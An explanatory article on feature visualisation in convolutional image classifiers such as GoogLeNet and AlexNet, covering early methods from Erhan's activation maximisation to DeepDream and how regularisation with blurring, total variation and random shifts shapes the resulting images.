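# Feature visualisation in convolutional networks: from single neurons to groups of neurons and cross-layer circuits

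## What is there to visualise inside a convolutional network?

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying neural networks that recognise images. A researcher picks part of a trained network, such as one detector deep inside it, then either searches a photograph collection for the images that make that part respond most strongly or has a computer build such an image from scratch. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the second approach in 2009. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare it to a 1950s neuroscience experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation.

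It is easy to read too much into these pictures. Someone who sees an image full of drooping dog ears, labelled with a unit's number, may conclude that the unit is an ear detector. That could mean several different things, and distinguishing them requires some terms for what a network contains.

### Layers, channels and activations

A convolutional neural network is a function that takes pixel values and returns a score for each class in a list, such as "husky" or "strawberry". The scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. Scientific American's *Teaching Machines to See* describes how the network guesses a label for each of a million or more labelled photographs, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between guess and label. Feature visualisation does not change the trained weights.

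A convolutional network has layers between the input pixels and the output scores. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) explains a convolutional layer using a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which amounts to 32 × 32 × 3 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A filter is a small block of weights, say 5 × 5 × 3. The layer places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the value underneath, and adds up the products and a constant to get one number. It then repeats this at every other position where the filter fits. There are 28 × 28 positions in all, so the result is a 28 × 28 map of numbers, which are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Six filters produce six maps, and each filter in the next layer takes all six as input.

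Each number also passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

The number a filter outputs at one position is called an activation. Strictly speaking, a neuron is one filter at one position, so it produces a single activation. A channel is one filter applied at every position, together with the resulting map of activations. "Unit" can mean either when the difference does not matter. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Nguyen and colleagues use "neuron", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and in much of the work on the network GoogLeNet, "neuron" means a whole channel.

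### The networks and the photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its yearly contest asked entrants to sort images into 1,000 classes, around a hundred of which were kinds of dog. AlexNet, an eight-layer network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won in 2012. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, won in 2014. Its designers, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), report in *Going deeper with convolutions* that it has 22 layers with weights and a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019) gives GoogLeNet's top-5 error as about 6.67%, meaning that for roughly one image in fifteen the right label was not among the network's five best guesses.

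Most of GoogLeNet consists of modules that run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting maps. One module, which later papers call mixed4d, has a grid of 14 × 14 positions. At each position it has 528 channels: 112 from 1 × 1 filters, 288 from 3 × 3 filters, 64 from 5 × 5 filters and 64 from a branch that first takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A single photograph of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers therefore produces a block of 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 activations. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) treat this block as a cube that can be sliced into cells, sheets or columns. Each cell is a neuron, each sheet is a channel, and each column holds everything the layer computes about one position.

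The region of the photograph that can affect one cell is the neuron's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width, which multiplies each layer's filter width minus one by the strides (step sizes) of all earlier layers, then adds 1 to the sum of these products. For GoogLeNet, this gives 7 pixels after the first convolution, 59 at the first module (mixed3a), and 363 at mixed4d, which is wider than the image. These widths are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

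GoogLeNet became the standard network to study for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose it because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. It was also fairly small. When the online journal Distill opened a series on the network's internal wiring in 2020, the organisers estimated that it had around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one. (They must have meant channels, since mixed4d alone has ten times that many neurons in the strict sense.) The work already done on GoogLeNet then became another reason to study it. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 quite well, and called GoogLeNet the obvious target for anyone hoping to understand one network completely. Gorton (2024) returned to it with newer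 tools, years after transformers had displaced convolutional networks in most vision work.

Much of what follows rests on one old network that researchers chose partly because it was easy to interpret. Its results may well make feature visualisation look more effective than it generally is.

### Gradients, and how attribution differs

A network is differentiable from end to end, so we can compute how much any activation would change if one input number changed slightly. The gradient of the activation with respect to the image contains one such value for each of the 150,528 input numbers.

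For example, a toy neuron that reads two pixels, p and q, could have the activation a = max(0, 2p − q). With p = 3 and q = 1, the activation is 5 and the gradient is (2, −1), so brightening p by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the activation and brightening q by 0.1 subtracts 0.1. With p = 1 and q = 3, the sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. The gradient is also zero, because no small change to either pixel has any effect. A neuron in mixed4d chains many such steps together, and one backward pass through the network computes its gradient by the chain rule. Training uses the same calculation, applied to the weights instead of the pixels. Activation maximisation, the main way of building images for feature visualisation, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction of the gradient, with precautions against noise.

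Attribution also uses gradients. Feature visualisation fixes a unit and looks for images that make its activation high, whereas attribution fixes the image and estimates how much each part of it, or each part of the network, contributed to a result. The version in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 and each extra unit of activation would add 0.5 to the "Labrador retriever" score, its attribution is 1.5. This is a straight-line approximation to a curved function, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledge that no attribution method has yet proved clearly right. Some older papers use "feature visualization" for what is now called attribution, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization*.

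### What can serve as the target

Any number that the network computes can be the thing to maximise. These are the usual choices:

| Target | Number to raise | In GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | The activation of one channel at one position | One of 103,488 in mixed4d |
| One channel | That channel's activations across all positions | One of 528 in mixed4d |
| A whole layer | The squares of all the layer's activations | The recipe behind the DeepDream images |
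| A class score | The class's output before the final normalisation | One of 1,000 |
| A class probability | The same output after normalisation | One of 1,000 |
| A direction | A weighted sum of several neurons or channels | Any mixture the researcher chooses |

A neuron's visualisation is a single patch no larger than its receptive field, while a channel's fills the frame. Receptive fields are small in early layers, so the channel visualisations for those layers in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* look like one motif repeated across the frame.

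To visualise a class, a researcher can maximise either its score or its probability, and the choice affects the image. The softmax function computes a class's probability by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If two classes both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. If one score falls to 0, the other class's probability rises to 0.88, even though its own score has not changed. Maximising the probability can therefore produce an image that mostly suppresses the other classes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images by maximising raw scores, though they note that this may be because the softmax is harder to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues argue for maximising the probability. Maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to raise the score for "impala" as well, sometimes further, because the two antelopes look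 alike. Maximising the probability brings out the features that distinguish one class from the others. Both points seem right, and the better target depends on whether the researcher wants to know what activates a unit or what distinguishes it from similar units.

### Activation space

The last row of the table can be illustrated with a graph of just two units. The horizontal axis shows the activation of a floppy-ear unit, and the vertical axis shows the activation of a fur unit. Each photograph is a dot. The ReLU rules out negative values, so all the dots fall in the upper right quarter. A spaniel might be at (4, 3), a husky, which has pricked ears, at (0, 3), and a teapot at the origin.

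An arrow along the horizontal axis represents the floppy-ear unit alone. An arrow at 45 degrees, roughly (0.71, 0.71), represents an equal mixture of the two units. A photograph's value along that arrow is the sum of its two activations, each multiplied by 0.71. The spaniel's value is 0.71 × 4 + 0.71 × 3, or about 5, and the husky's is about 2.1. Each arrow is a direction, and a single neuron is the special case where the direction lies along an axis.

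The activation space of the whole mixed4d layer has 103,488 axes, one for each neuron, and each photograph is one point in it. Because the same filters run at every position, it is often more convenient to treat the positions separately, so that one photograph gives 196 points in a space of 528 axes. Geometrically, the axes are no more special than any other direction. Whether training makes them special is an empirical question, but one reason to suspect it might is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

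### Three claims about one unit

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found several channels in GoogLeNet that appear to detect floppy ears, each for a slightly different droop, length or setting. Calling one of them "a floppy-ear detector" runs together three claims:

- **What activates it:** floppy ears in an image raise the channel's activation.
- **What it signals on real images:** when the channel is high on an ordinary photograph, the photograph shows a floppy ear.
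- **What the network uses it for:** later layers draw on the channel to recognise floppy-eared dogs.

Each of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, suppose floppy ears raise the channel's activation, but so do the flaps of leather bags, and the photographs contain far more bags than spaniels. Suppose also that later layers use the channel only as evidence for bags. Then ears activate the channel, but a high value does not indicate an ear, and the network does not use the channel to recognise dogs.

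Or suppose the channel responds to a wavy fur that, in ImageNet, almost always appears beside a floppy ear. A high value then reliably indicates a floppy ear. But the channel stays at zero for an ear without that fur, and if its outgoing weights are close to zero, the network makes little use of the channel. Researchers have disagreed over similar cases, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observe in *Zoom In* that the field lacks clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that correlates with the object.

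Finally, suppose the channel responds to mown grass. People often photograph Labradors on lawns, so later layers use the channel's activation to raise the Labrador score, and the network recognises fewer Labradors without it. But dogs' ears don't activate the channel, and a high activation on a new photograph is more likely to indicate a golf course than a Labrador.

An optimised image is evidence about what activates a unit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue that it establishes a causal link, because everything in the image is there to make the unit fire more. Drawn or rendered test images, such as an ear at a series of angles, provide the same kind of evidence with tighter control over the input. Reading the weights that lead into the unit also provides it. None of these methods shows how often the pattern appears in photographs, or what else appears with it.

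To learn what a unit signals, researchers need real images. They usually sample the training set and keep the images that activate the unit most, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes. These dataset examples can mislead in two ways. First, if a unit fires for a bird on a branch, an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Second, the top images, of which nine are commonly shown, cover only the extreme. All nine could be spaniels while most of the images that activate the unit moderately are handbags, so a fair test has to sample the whole range of activations.

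Evidence of how the network uses a unit has to come from the rest of the network: the weights leading out of the unit, attribution from later layers, or an experiment that removes the unit. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Removal is the most direct of these tests because it changes the network and measures the result. But it doesn't identify what the unit responds to, since removing the grass channel would also change the network's output.

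## What did the early, improvised experiments do and find?

Between 2009 and 2015, a few groups developed most of the basic methods for visualising the inside of an image network. They studied different networks and mostly judged the results by eye.

### One preferred pattern per unit

In 2009 researchers could already look at the first layer of a network, by displaying each unit's weights as a small image, usually of a stroke or an edge. The weights of units further up don't line up with pixels. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for the image that a higher unit responds to most:

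x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, h(x) is the unit's activation (before the final squashing function), and ‖x‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without the constraint, the search could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast, since doubling every pixel value doubles a first-layer unit's activation, leaving aside the constant term. With the norm fixed at ρ, only the pattern can change. For a first-layer unit, the resulting image is the unit's own filter, so the method agrees with the older practice wherever it works.

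Erhan and colleagues used two networks, neither of them convolutional. One was a deep belief net, a stack of layers that each learn a probability model of the layer below. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers each learn to restore a corrupted copy of their input. They trained both without labels on 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and, separately, on 100,000 patches of natural photographs (12 × 12 pixels).

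For each unit, Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, took a step along the gradient, rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, and repeated this until the activation had nearly stopped rising. They did this from nine random starts. Most starts ended on roughly the same pattern, with similar activations, although a third-layer unit is a complicated function of its input and different starts would be expected to end on different peaks. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units had one dominant peak, at least in networks trained on data like this. Some of the third-layer patterns for digits looked like pseudo-digits, and some of those for photographs looked like corners.

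On somewhat larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple. Researchers later found several distinct preferred patterns for many units in networks trained on ImageNet.

They also ran a check that few later researchers repeated. They fed each unit's optimised pattern back into the network and recorded how strongly it activated the other units, after correcting for units that respond to almost everything. Each pattern activated mainly its own unit, which matters because a pattern that activated half the layer would reveal little about any one unit. Like the optimised images, though, the check provides evidence only about what activates a unit.

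### Explaining a unit through the layer below

Erhan and colleagues tested their method against one from 2008, in which Lee, Ekanadham and Ng described a second-layer unit by the first-layer filters it draws on. They took the filters with the largest weights into the unit, multiplied each by its weight, and added up the results. If a unit has a weight of 0.8 from a vertical-edge filter and 0.7 from a horizontal-edge filter, the sum looks like a corner. Lee's group reported corner detectors in a deep belief net trained on natural images. In 2009 Lee and other colleagues extended the method to a third layer. The method was an early attempt to explain a unit by its connections, as circuits researchers did with better tools a decade later.

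The method has no rule for how many filters to keep, and Erhan and colleagues describe their choice of 100 as subjective. Keeping only a few strong connections can mislead, because many weak ones may together outweigh them. The sum also leaves out the nonlinear step between the layers.

A little calculus shows how the two methods are related. Suppose the second-layer unit computes h(x) = v · σ(Wx), where the rows of W are the first-layer filters, v holds the unit's weights and σ is the squashing function. The gradient is then

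∂h/∂x = v · diag(σ′(Wx)) · W

where the middle term scales each filter by how responsive its unit currently is. If no first-layer unit is saturated, those scale factors are all similar and the gradient points roughly along v · W, which is Lee's weighted sum. So Lee's picture approximates the direction of one gradient step, whereas activation maximisation takes many steps and recomputes the scale factors each time.

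On the second layer of the digit network, the weighted sums showed only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found. In a third method, which works only on deep belief nets, Erhan and colleagues held one unit on and let the network generate images. The averages of these images looked like whole digits. The images from activation maximisation were sharper and seemed "more interesting", but Erhan and colleagues admitted that they had no objective measure for comparing the three methods.

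### The cat neuron

The best-known unit of the period was also in a non-convolutional network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. Each neuron took input from a small region of the layer below, as in a convolutional network, but neurons at different positions did not share weights. The researchers then looked for neurons that responded to human faces, human bodies and cats.

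Le and colleagues found these neurons with labelled test images. The cat test used 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 random pictures from ImageNet. For every neuron, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and recorded the best accuracy of the rule "above the threshold means cat". The cat neuron is the one that had the highest accuracy.

| Test | Always answering "no" | Best neuron, untrained network | Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | Best neuron, trained network |
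|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% |
| Cats | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.8% |

(A few of these figures differ by up to 0.6 points elsewhere in the paper.)

Le and colleagues chose the best of many neurons, and its threshold, using the same images that supplied the final score, which inflates that score. But they scored the untrained network the same way, and its best cat neuron reached only 66%, so training accounts for about nine points. They also retrained the network after removing frames in which a face-detection program found a face, and the best face neuron fell from 81.7% to 72.5%. These controls were good by the standards of the time, and they bear on what a neuron signals on real images, which most of the other early work did not examine. The result is still modest, since the cat neuron gets one image in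 four wrong.

The neuron was visualised in two ways after it had been selected. An image optimised to activate it, with fixed norm as in Erhan's method, showed a cat's face. The other visualisation was the set of test images that activated the neuron most. I would put less weight on those, because over a third of the test images were cats and the neuron had been selected for separating them from the rest.

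 The optimised image is better evidence, because the search that produced it never saw the test photographs.

### Tracing activations back through real photographs

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, turned to networks like AlexNet. They objected that Erhan's method needs a careful starting image and reveals nothing about a unit's invariances, meaning the variety of inputs that it treats alike. Their alternative, deconvolution, starts from a photograph that activates a channel strongly and works backwards:

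1. Run the photograph through the network, keep one activation in the chosen layer and set the others to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the method records where that value sat and puts it back there.
3. Set negative values to zero.
4. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped, to spread the values over the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each lower layer until the result is an image.

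The result looks like a fragment of the photograph with everything irrelevant to the activation faded out. Zeiler and Fergus showed the projections for each channel's nine strongest activations next to the original patches. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed the grass behind the objects. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses.

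They checked some of this by sliding a grey square over three test photographs. When the square covered the region that appeared in a channel's projection, the channel's activation dropped sharply. A strong activation is also poor evidence that the network relies on a channel for its answer. In one photograph, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to lettering on a car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel.

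In AlexNet's first two layers, the pictures also revealed gaps in the range of detail that the filters covered, and artefacts from the wide spacing between filter positions. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and halved the spacing, and the top-5 error of a single network fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. This is decent evidence that the pictures can expose design faults, but it doesn't confirm the interpretation of any particular channel.

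Some of the crispness comes from the photographs. Step 2 copies positions recorded during the forward pass, so a projection contains information that the activation does not (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*).

### Images of a class

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, went back to optimisation and, as far as they knew, were the first to apply it to an ImageNet convolutional network. They maximised

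S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the raw score of one class for image I, and λ sets the price of large pixel values. This replaces Erhan's fixed norm with a penalty. They started from a blank image, and at the end they added back the average training image, which the network's inputs have subtracted.

The output layer is a reasonable place to test the method because the training labels determine which class each output stands for. Le and colleagues, by contrast, needed a labelled test set to find their cat neuron. However, the viewer also knows the class, and someone who reads "dalmatian" above an image of black spots will find the dog more easily than someone who has to guess. Simonyan and colleagues did not report a test with unlabelled images.

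They also showed that deconvolution is almost the same calculation as the gradient, except at the ReLU. The gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU if the neuron's input was positive on the forward pass, while deconvolution passes it if the signal itself is positive. If the input was −2 and the returning signal is 3, the gradient blocks the signal and deconvolution passes it. If the input was 2 and the signal is −3, the reverse happens. In today's terms, deconvolution is closer to attribution than to activation maximisation, because it explains one activation on one photograph.

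### Rebuilding an image from a whole layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, put a different question: how much of a photograph can one recover from a layer's activations? They looked for an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ₀ is the list of the layer's activations for the original photograph, Φ(x) is the same list for the candidate image, and R(x) penalises unnatural images. If Φ₀ is (2, 0, 5) and a candidate gives (2, 1, 4), the first term is 2/29, or about 0.07. The idea was old. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit similar algorithms to Williams in 1986 and to Linden and Kindermann in 1989, on much smaller networks and without a penalty for unnatural images.

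They applied it to all 20 processing steps of a copy of AlexNet, with 100 photographs that the network had not trained on. The first few layers preserved the photograph almost completely, and the later convolutional layers kept a faithful but increasingly fuzzy version. They recovered a jumble of parts from the fully connected layers near the output. One flamingo was reconstructed as several flamingos at different positions and sizes, which suggests that these layers record that flamingo parts are present but not exactly where.

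Mahendran and Vedaldi measured their error as the distance between the two lists of activations relative to the typical distance between two photographs. It ran from about 8% to 26% at the settings they chose. For the last layer it was 8.5%. A weaker penalty reduced this to 5.3%, but the resulting images barely resembled natural ones. They chose the stronger penalty partly because its images were easier to interpret.

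Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a layer's activations, and recovered colours and rough contours even from the final class probabilities. Such a network learns what photographs usually look like, so it can add plausible detail that is missing from the activations.

Inversion shows what information a layer retains, but not which neurons carry it or whether later layers use it. Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted parts of layers, which made their work an early visualisation of groups of neurons. AlexNet's designers had split its channels into two streams to run it on two graphics processors. Images rebuilt from one stream contained mostly broad areas of colour, while images from the other contained mostly fine detail in light and dark. Nothing in the training had explicitly encouraged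 this difference.

### A live view, and the first full catalogue

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced software that displayed the activations of every channel in a near-copy of AlexNet while a user moved in front of a webcam. The fifth convolutional layer appeared as 256 small grey maps of 13 × 13 activations. When the user selected a channel, the software showed images optimised to activate it, the nine training images that activated it most strongly, and deconvolutions of those nine images.

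Channel 151 in that layer responded to faces, although ImageNet has no face class. The nine training images that activated it most all showed humans, but it also responded to a cat and to lions in live and loaded images. Channel 2 looked like a dog-face detector, judging by its top nine images, but in front of the webcam it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The optimised images contained hints of flowers, but the top nine images alone would not have revealed this response. These findings are anecdotal, because a user holding objects up to a camera leaves no record of which ones got no response. Still, the user can cover or remove an object and watch what happens, so the toolbox can be used for crude experiments as well as for display.

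The second half of the work improved the optimised images by alternating gradient steps with corrections such as blurring. The main figures show hand-picked channels, but the supplement has an image for every channel in all five convolutional layers, or roughly 1,400 images if the layers had AlexNet's usual widths.

That catalogue came after the reconstruction of whole layers, and Lee's weighted filters came before Erhan's pictures of single units. So the progression from neurons to groups to circuits is a better description of how the ideas relate than of the order in which people had them.

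### DeepDream

The images that made feature visualisation famous came from an attempt to make a network add detail to a photograph. Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, worked on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results. In an interview with Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, he recalled waking from a nightmare and trying the idea at two in the morning. The network added details, "but not the ones I expected". The historian of science Miller, in *DeepDream*, dates the night to 18 May 2015, though one of the early images that Bailey reproduces is dated 16 May. Miller also traces the idea to the inversion work at Oxford, where Mahendran and Vedaldi were based. A photograph of a cat turned into a creature with extra eyes and dog-like features all over its body. Mordvintsev posted his images on an internal site,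 and they spread through the company.

Google published the method a month later. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described two procedures. The first, much like Simonyan's, started from noise and optimised for a class such as "banana". For "dumbbell", it produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

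The dumbbell images are good evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score, and ordinary dataset examples could not have separated the effect of the arm from that of the weight. The explanation is a guess. One could test it by counting arms in the training photographs, or by showing the network dumbbells on a rack and arms holding nothing, but *Inceptionism* reports neither test.

The second procedure became known as DeepDream. It starts from any photograph and picks a layer instead of a unit, with the instruction "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" With the layer's squared activations as the target, usually halved to ½Σaᵢ², the gradient is

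Σ aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x

so each neuron pulls the image towards its own preferred pattern with a force proportional to its current activation. If a cloud gives a bird neuron an activation of 3 and a tower neuron 0.5, the bird neuron's gradient counts six times as much. The next image looks more like a bird, the bird neuron's activation rises, and the imbalance usually grows. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi analysed a close relative, which they called caricaturization, in which each neuron's weight stays fixed at its activation for the original photograph. They noted that objectives of this kind bring out combinations of neurons that are active together.

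Lower layers produced strokes and ornament, and higher layers produced animals and buildings, so the images give a rough sense of what each layer responds to. It is hard to learn anything more specific from them, because the starting photograph and the training set also affect the result. Towers appeared on horizons and birds appeared in leaves. The dogs came from the many dog breeds in ImageNet, and a network trained on photographs of places produced architecture instead. Every active neuron in the layer also contributes to the image, so it is impossible to tell from the image which neurons produced a particular bird.

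### What was left to the eye

When Google released the code, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, invited users to choose the layers, the number of iterations and the amount of zoom for themselves. That is fine for making art. The research papers left similar choices open, though to varying degrees:

| Work | Which units or images it showed | How it set the method | Check or comparison |
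|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | 36 units per layer for digits, 144 for photographs, with no stated rule of selection | Stopped when the activation levelled off | Patterns tested on other units; rival methods compared by eye |
| Le and colleagues | The best-scoring neuron for each of three concepts | Fixed norm; no stopping rule given | Baselines for accuracy, none for the images |
| Zeiler and Fergus | A random subset of channels | No optimisation, so no stopping point | Grey-square test on three photographs |
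| Simonyan and colleagues | "Several" classes | Penalty strength and stopping point not given | Raw score preferred to probability, partly by eye |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | A few reconstructions, with errors averaged over 100 photographs | Penalty strength chosen partly by eye | Numerical reconstruction error |
| Yosinski and colleagues | Hand-picked channels, plus the full catalogue | Four settings chosen after viewing 300 random combinations | Live input from a webcam |

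Zeiler and Fergus selected channels at random, which takes no extra effort and protects against showing only the ones that look good. The choice of settings is a subtler problem. If researchers look through 300 combinations and keep the ones that give recognisable images, the images' recognisability is no longer much evidence about the network. Yosinski and colleagues say that one can guess the class from the images in nearly every case, but they report no trial with people who didn't know the answer. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) says a major limitation of the whole approach is that interpretation usually rests on visual inspection by the people who invented the method.

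None of these papers compared its images with images made the same way from an untrained network. Le and colleagues had an untrained network but used it only for the accuracy figures. Without an image comparison, it is hard to say how much of the structure in the early images came from training, and how much came from the network's architecture and the penalties that researchers had tuned until the images looked right.

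## How is an image made for a single neuron?

Activation maximisation still works much as Erhan and colleagues described it in 2009. It starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it along the gradient to increase the neuron's activation. On networks trained on ImageNet, this search alone produces noise. Much of the later research has tried to guide the search towards images that people can interpret, and each way of guiding it also affects what the image can reveal about the neuron.

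### The plain search

1. Take a trained network, leave its weights alone, and choose a neuron.
2. Fill an image with faint random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and record the neuron's activation, a(x).
4. Run one backward pass to get the gradient ∂a/∂x, which has one value for every number in the image.
5. Add a small multiple η of the gradient to the image: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the activation levels off or a fixed number of steps has passed.

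*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the update in step 5 unchanged. Most images in *Feature Visualization* target a whole channel instead of a single neuron.

A four-pixel example shows what the search finds. Arrange the pixels in a ring, so that the fourth is next to the first, and take a neuron that computes 3x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄. Its response can grow without limit as the pixels get brighter, so subtract half the squared norm:

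J(x) = w · x − ½‖x‖², with w = (3, 1, 3, 1)

The gradient is w − x, which is zero only when x = w, so the best image is (3, 1, 3, 1). The neuron's response to it is 20. This image is the sum of a constant part, (2, 2, 2, 2), and an alternating part, (1, −1, 1, −1), which switches between light and dark at every pixel. That is the finest detail the ring can hold.

### Why the search ends in noise

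In a deep network, the plain search fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron responds to strongly. *Feature Visualization* reports that tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. After a long search, the image also shows some of what the neuron detects in photographs, but the meaningless patterns still dominate.

Part of the reason is that small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose the gradient has 150,528 values with an average size of 0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel value by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient raises the activation by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. A viewer would hardly notice the change to the image.

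Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness. These are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the label the network gives them. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published "fooling" images, which people can't recognise but a network classifies with high confidence. A plain search for an image that raises a class score, starting from noise, tends to produce something similar.

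The noisy image does activate the neuron, so it is a correct answer if the question is only what can activate it. But we learn very little from it about what the neuron's activation indicates in photographs, where such patterns don't occur.

The noise often has a checkerboard-like texture, partly because of the network's architecture. Many layers move their filters two pixels at a time instead of one (a stride of 2). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. With a stride of 2, the filter's positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every four and 1 at the rest, which makes a regular grid. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the edge would be multiplied by each of the four weights, and the gradient there would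 be their sum, 2. The grid therefore comes from the stride and isn't evidence of what the filter detects.

*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Some of its 1 × 1 filters have a stride of 2, so they skip three quarters of their input positions and pass no gradient back to those positions.

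Pooling has a similar effect. Max pooling passes the gradient back only to the position that held the largest value. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) followed the gradient backwards through several networks and found checkerboard-like patterns at the max-pooling steps. Average pooling, which shares the gradient among all positions, reduced the high-frequency content. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say that strides and pooling are an important part of the explanation, but that they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

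### Penalising fine detail

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced to this field, is a penalty of this kind. On the ring, we can subtract half the sum of the squared neighbour differences:

J(x) = w · x − ½‖x‖² − ½[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₄ − x₁)²]

By symmetry, the best image has the form (c + d, c − d, c + d, c − d), where c is the size of the constant part and d the size of the alternating part. Every neighbour difference is then 2d, and the objective simplifies to

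J = 8c − 2c² + 4d − 2d² − 8d²

where the last term is the new penalty. The best value of c is still 2, but the best value of d falls from 1 to 0.2, so the image becomes (2.2, 1.8, 2.2, 1.8). The penalty has cut the alternating part fivefold, although the neuron's weights really do contain it. Someone who saw only this image would conclude that the neuron responds to almost even brightness.

Blurring the image after each step works in much the same way. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and *Feature Visualization* shows that blurring in effect penalises higher-frequency waves more. Sharp edges also consist largely of high-frequency waves, so they fade along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better.

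These remedies are not always enough. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) combined blurring with random shifts and scaling, but the patterns caused by strided convolutions did not disappear completely.

### Moving the image around

Another remedy is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each gradient step. The search then maximises the average activation over these transformations, E[a(τ(x))], where τ is a random transformation.

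On the ring, suppose the image shifts by one pixel half of the time. Shifting the image has the same effect as giving the neuron the weights (1, 3, 1, 3), so the average weights are (2, 2, 2, 2). The best image is then also (2, 2, 2, 2), with no alternating part. Similarly, the checkerboards from strided layers fade because they depend on how the pixels line up with the layer's grid. A one-pixel shift barely changes the network's response to an ear many pixels wide, so the ear remains in the image.

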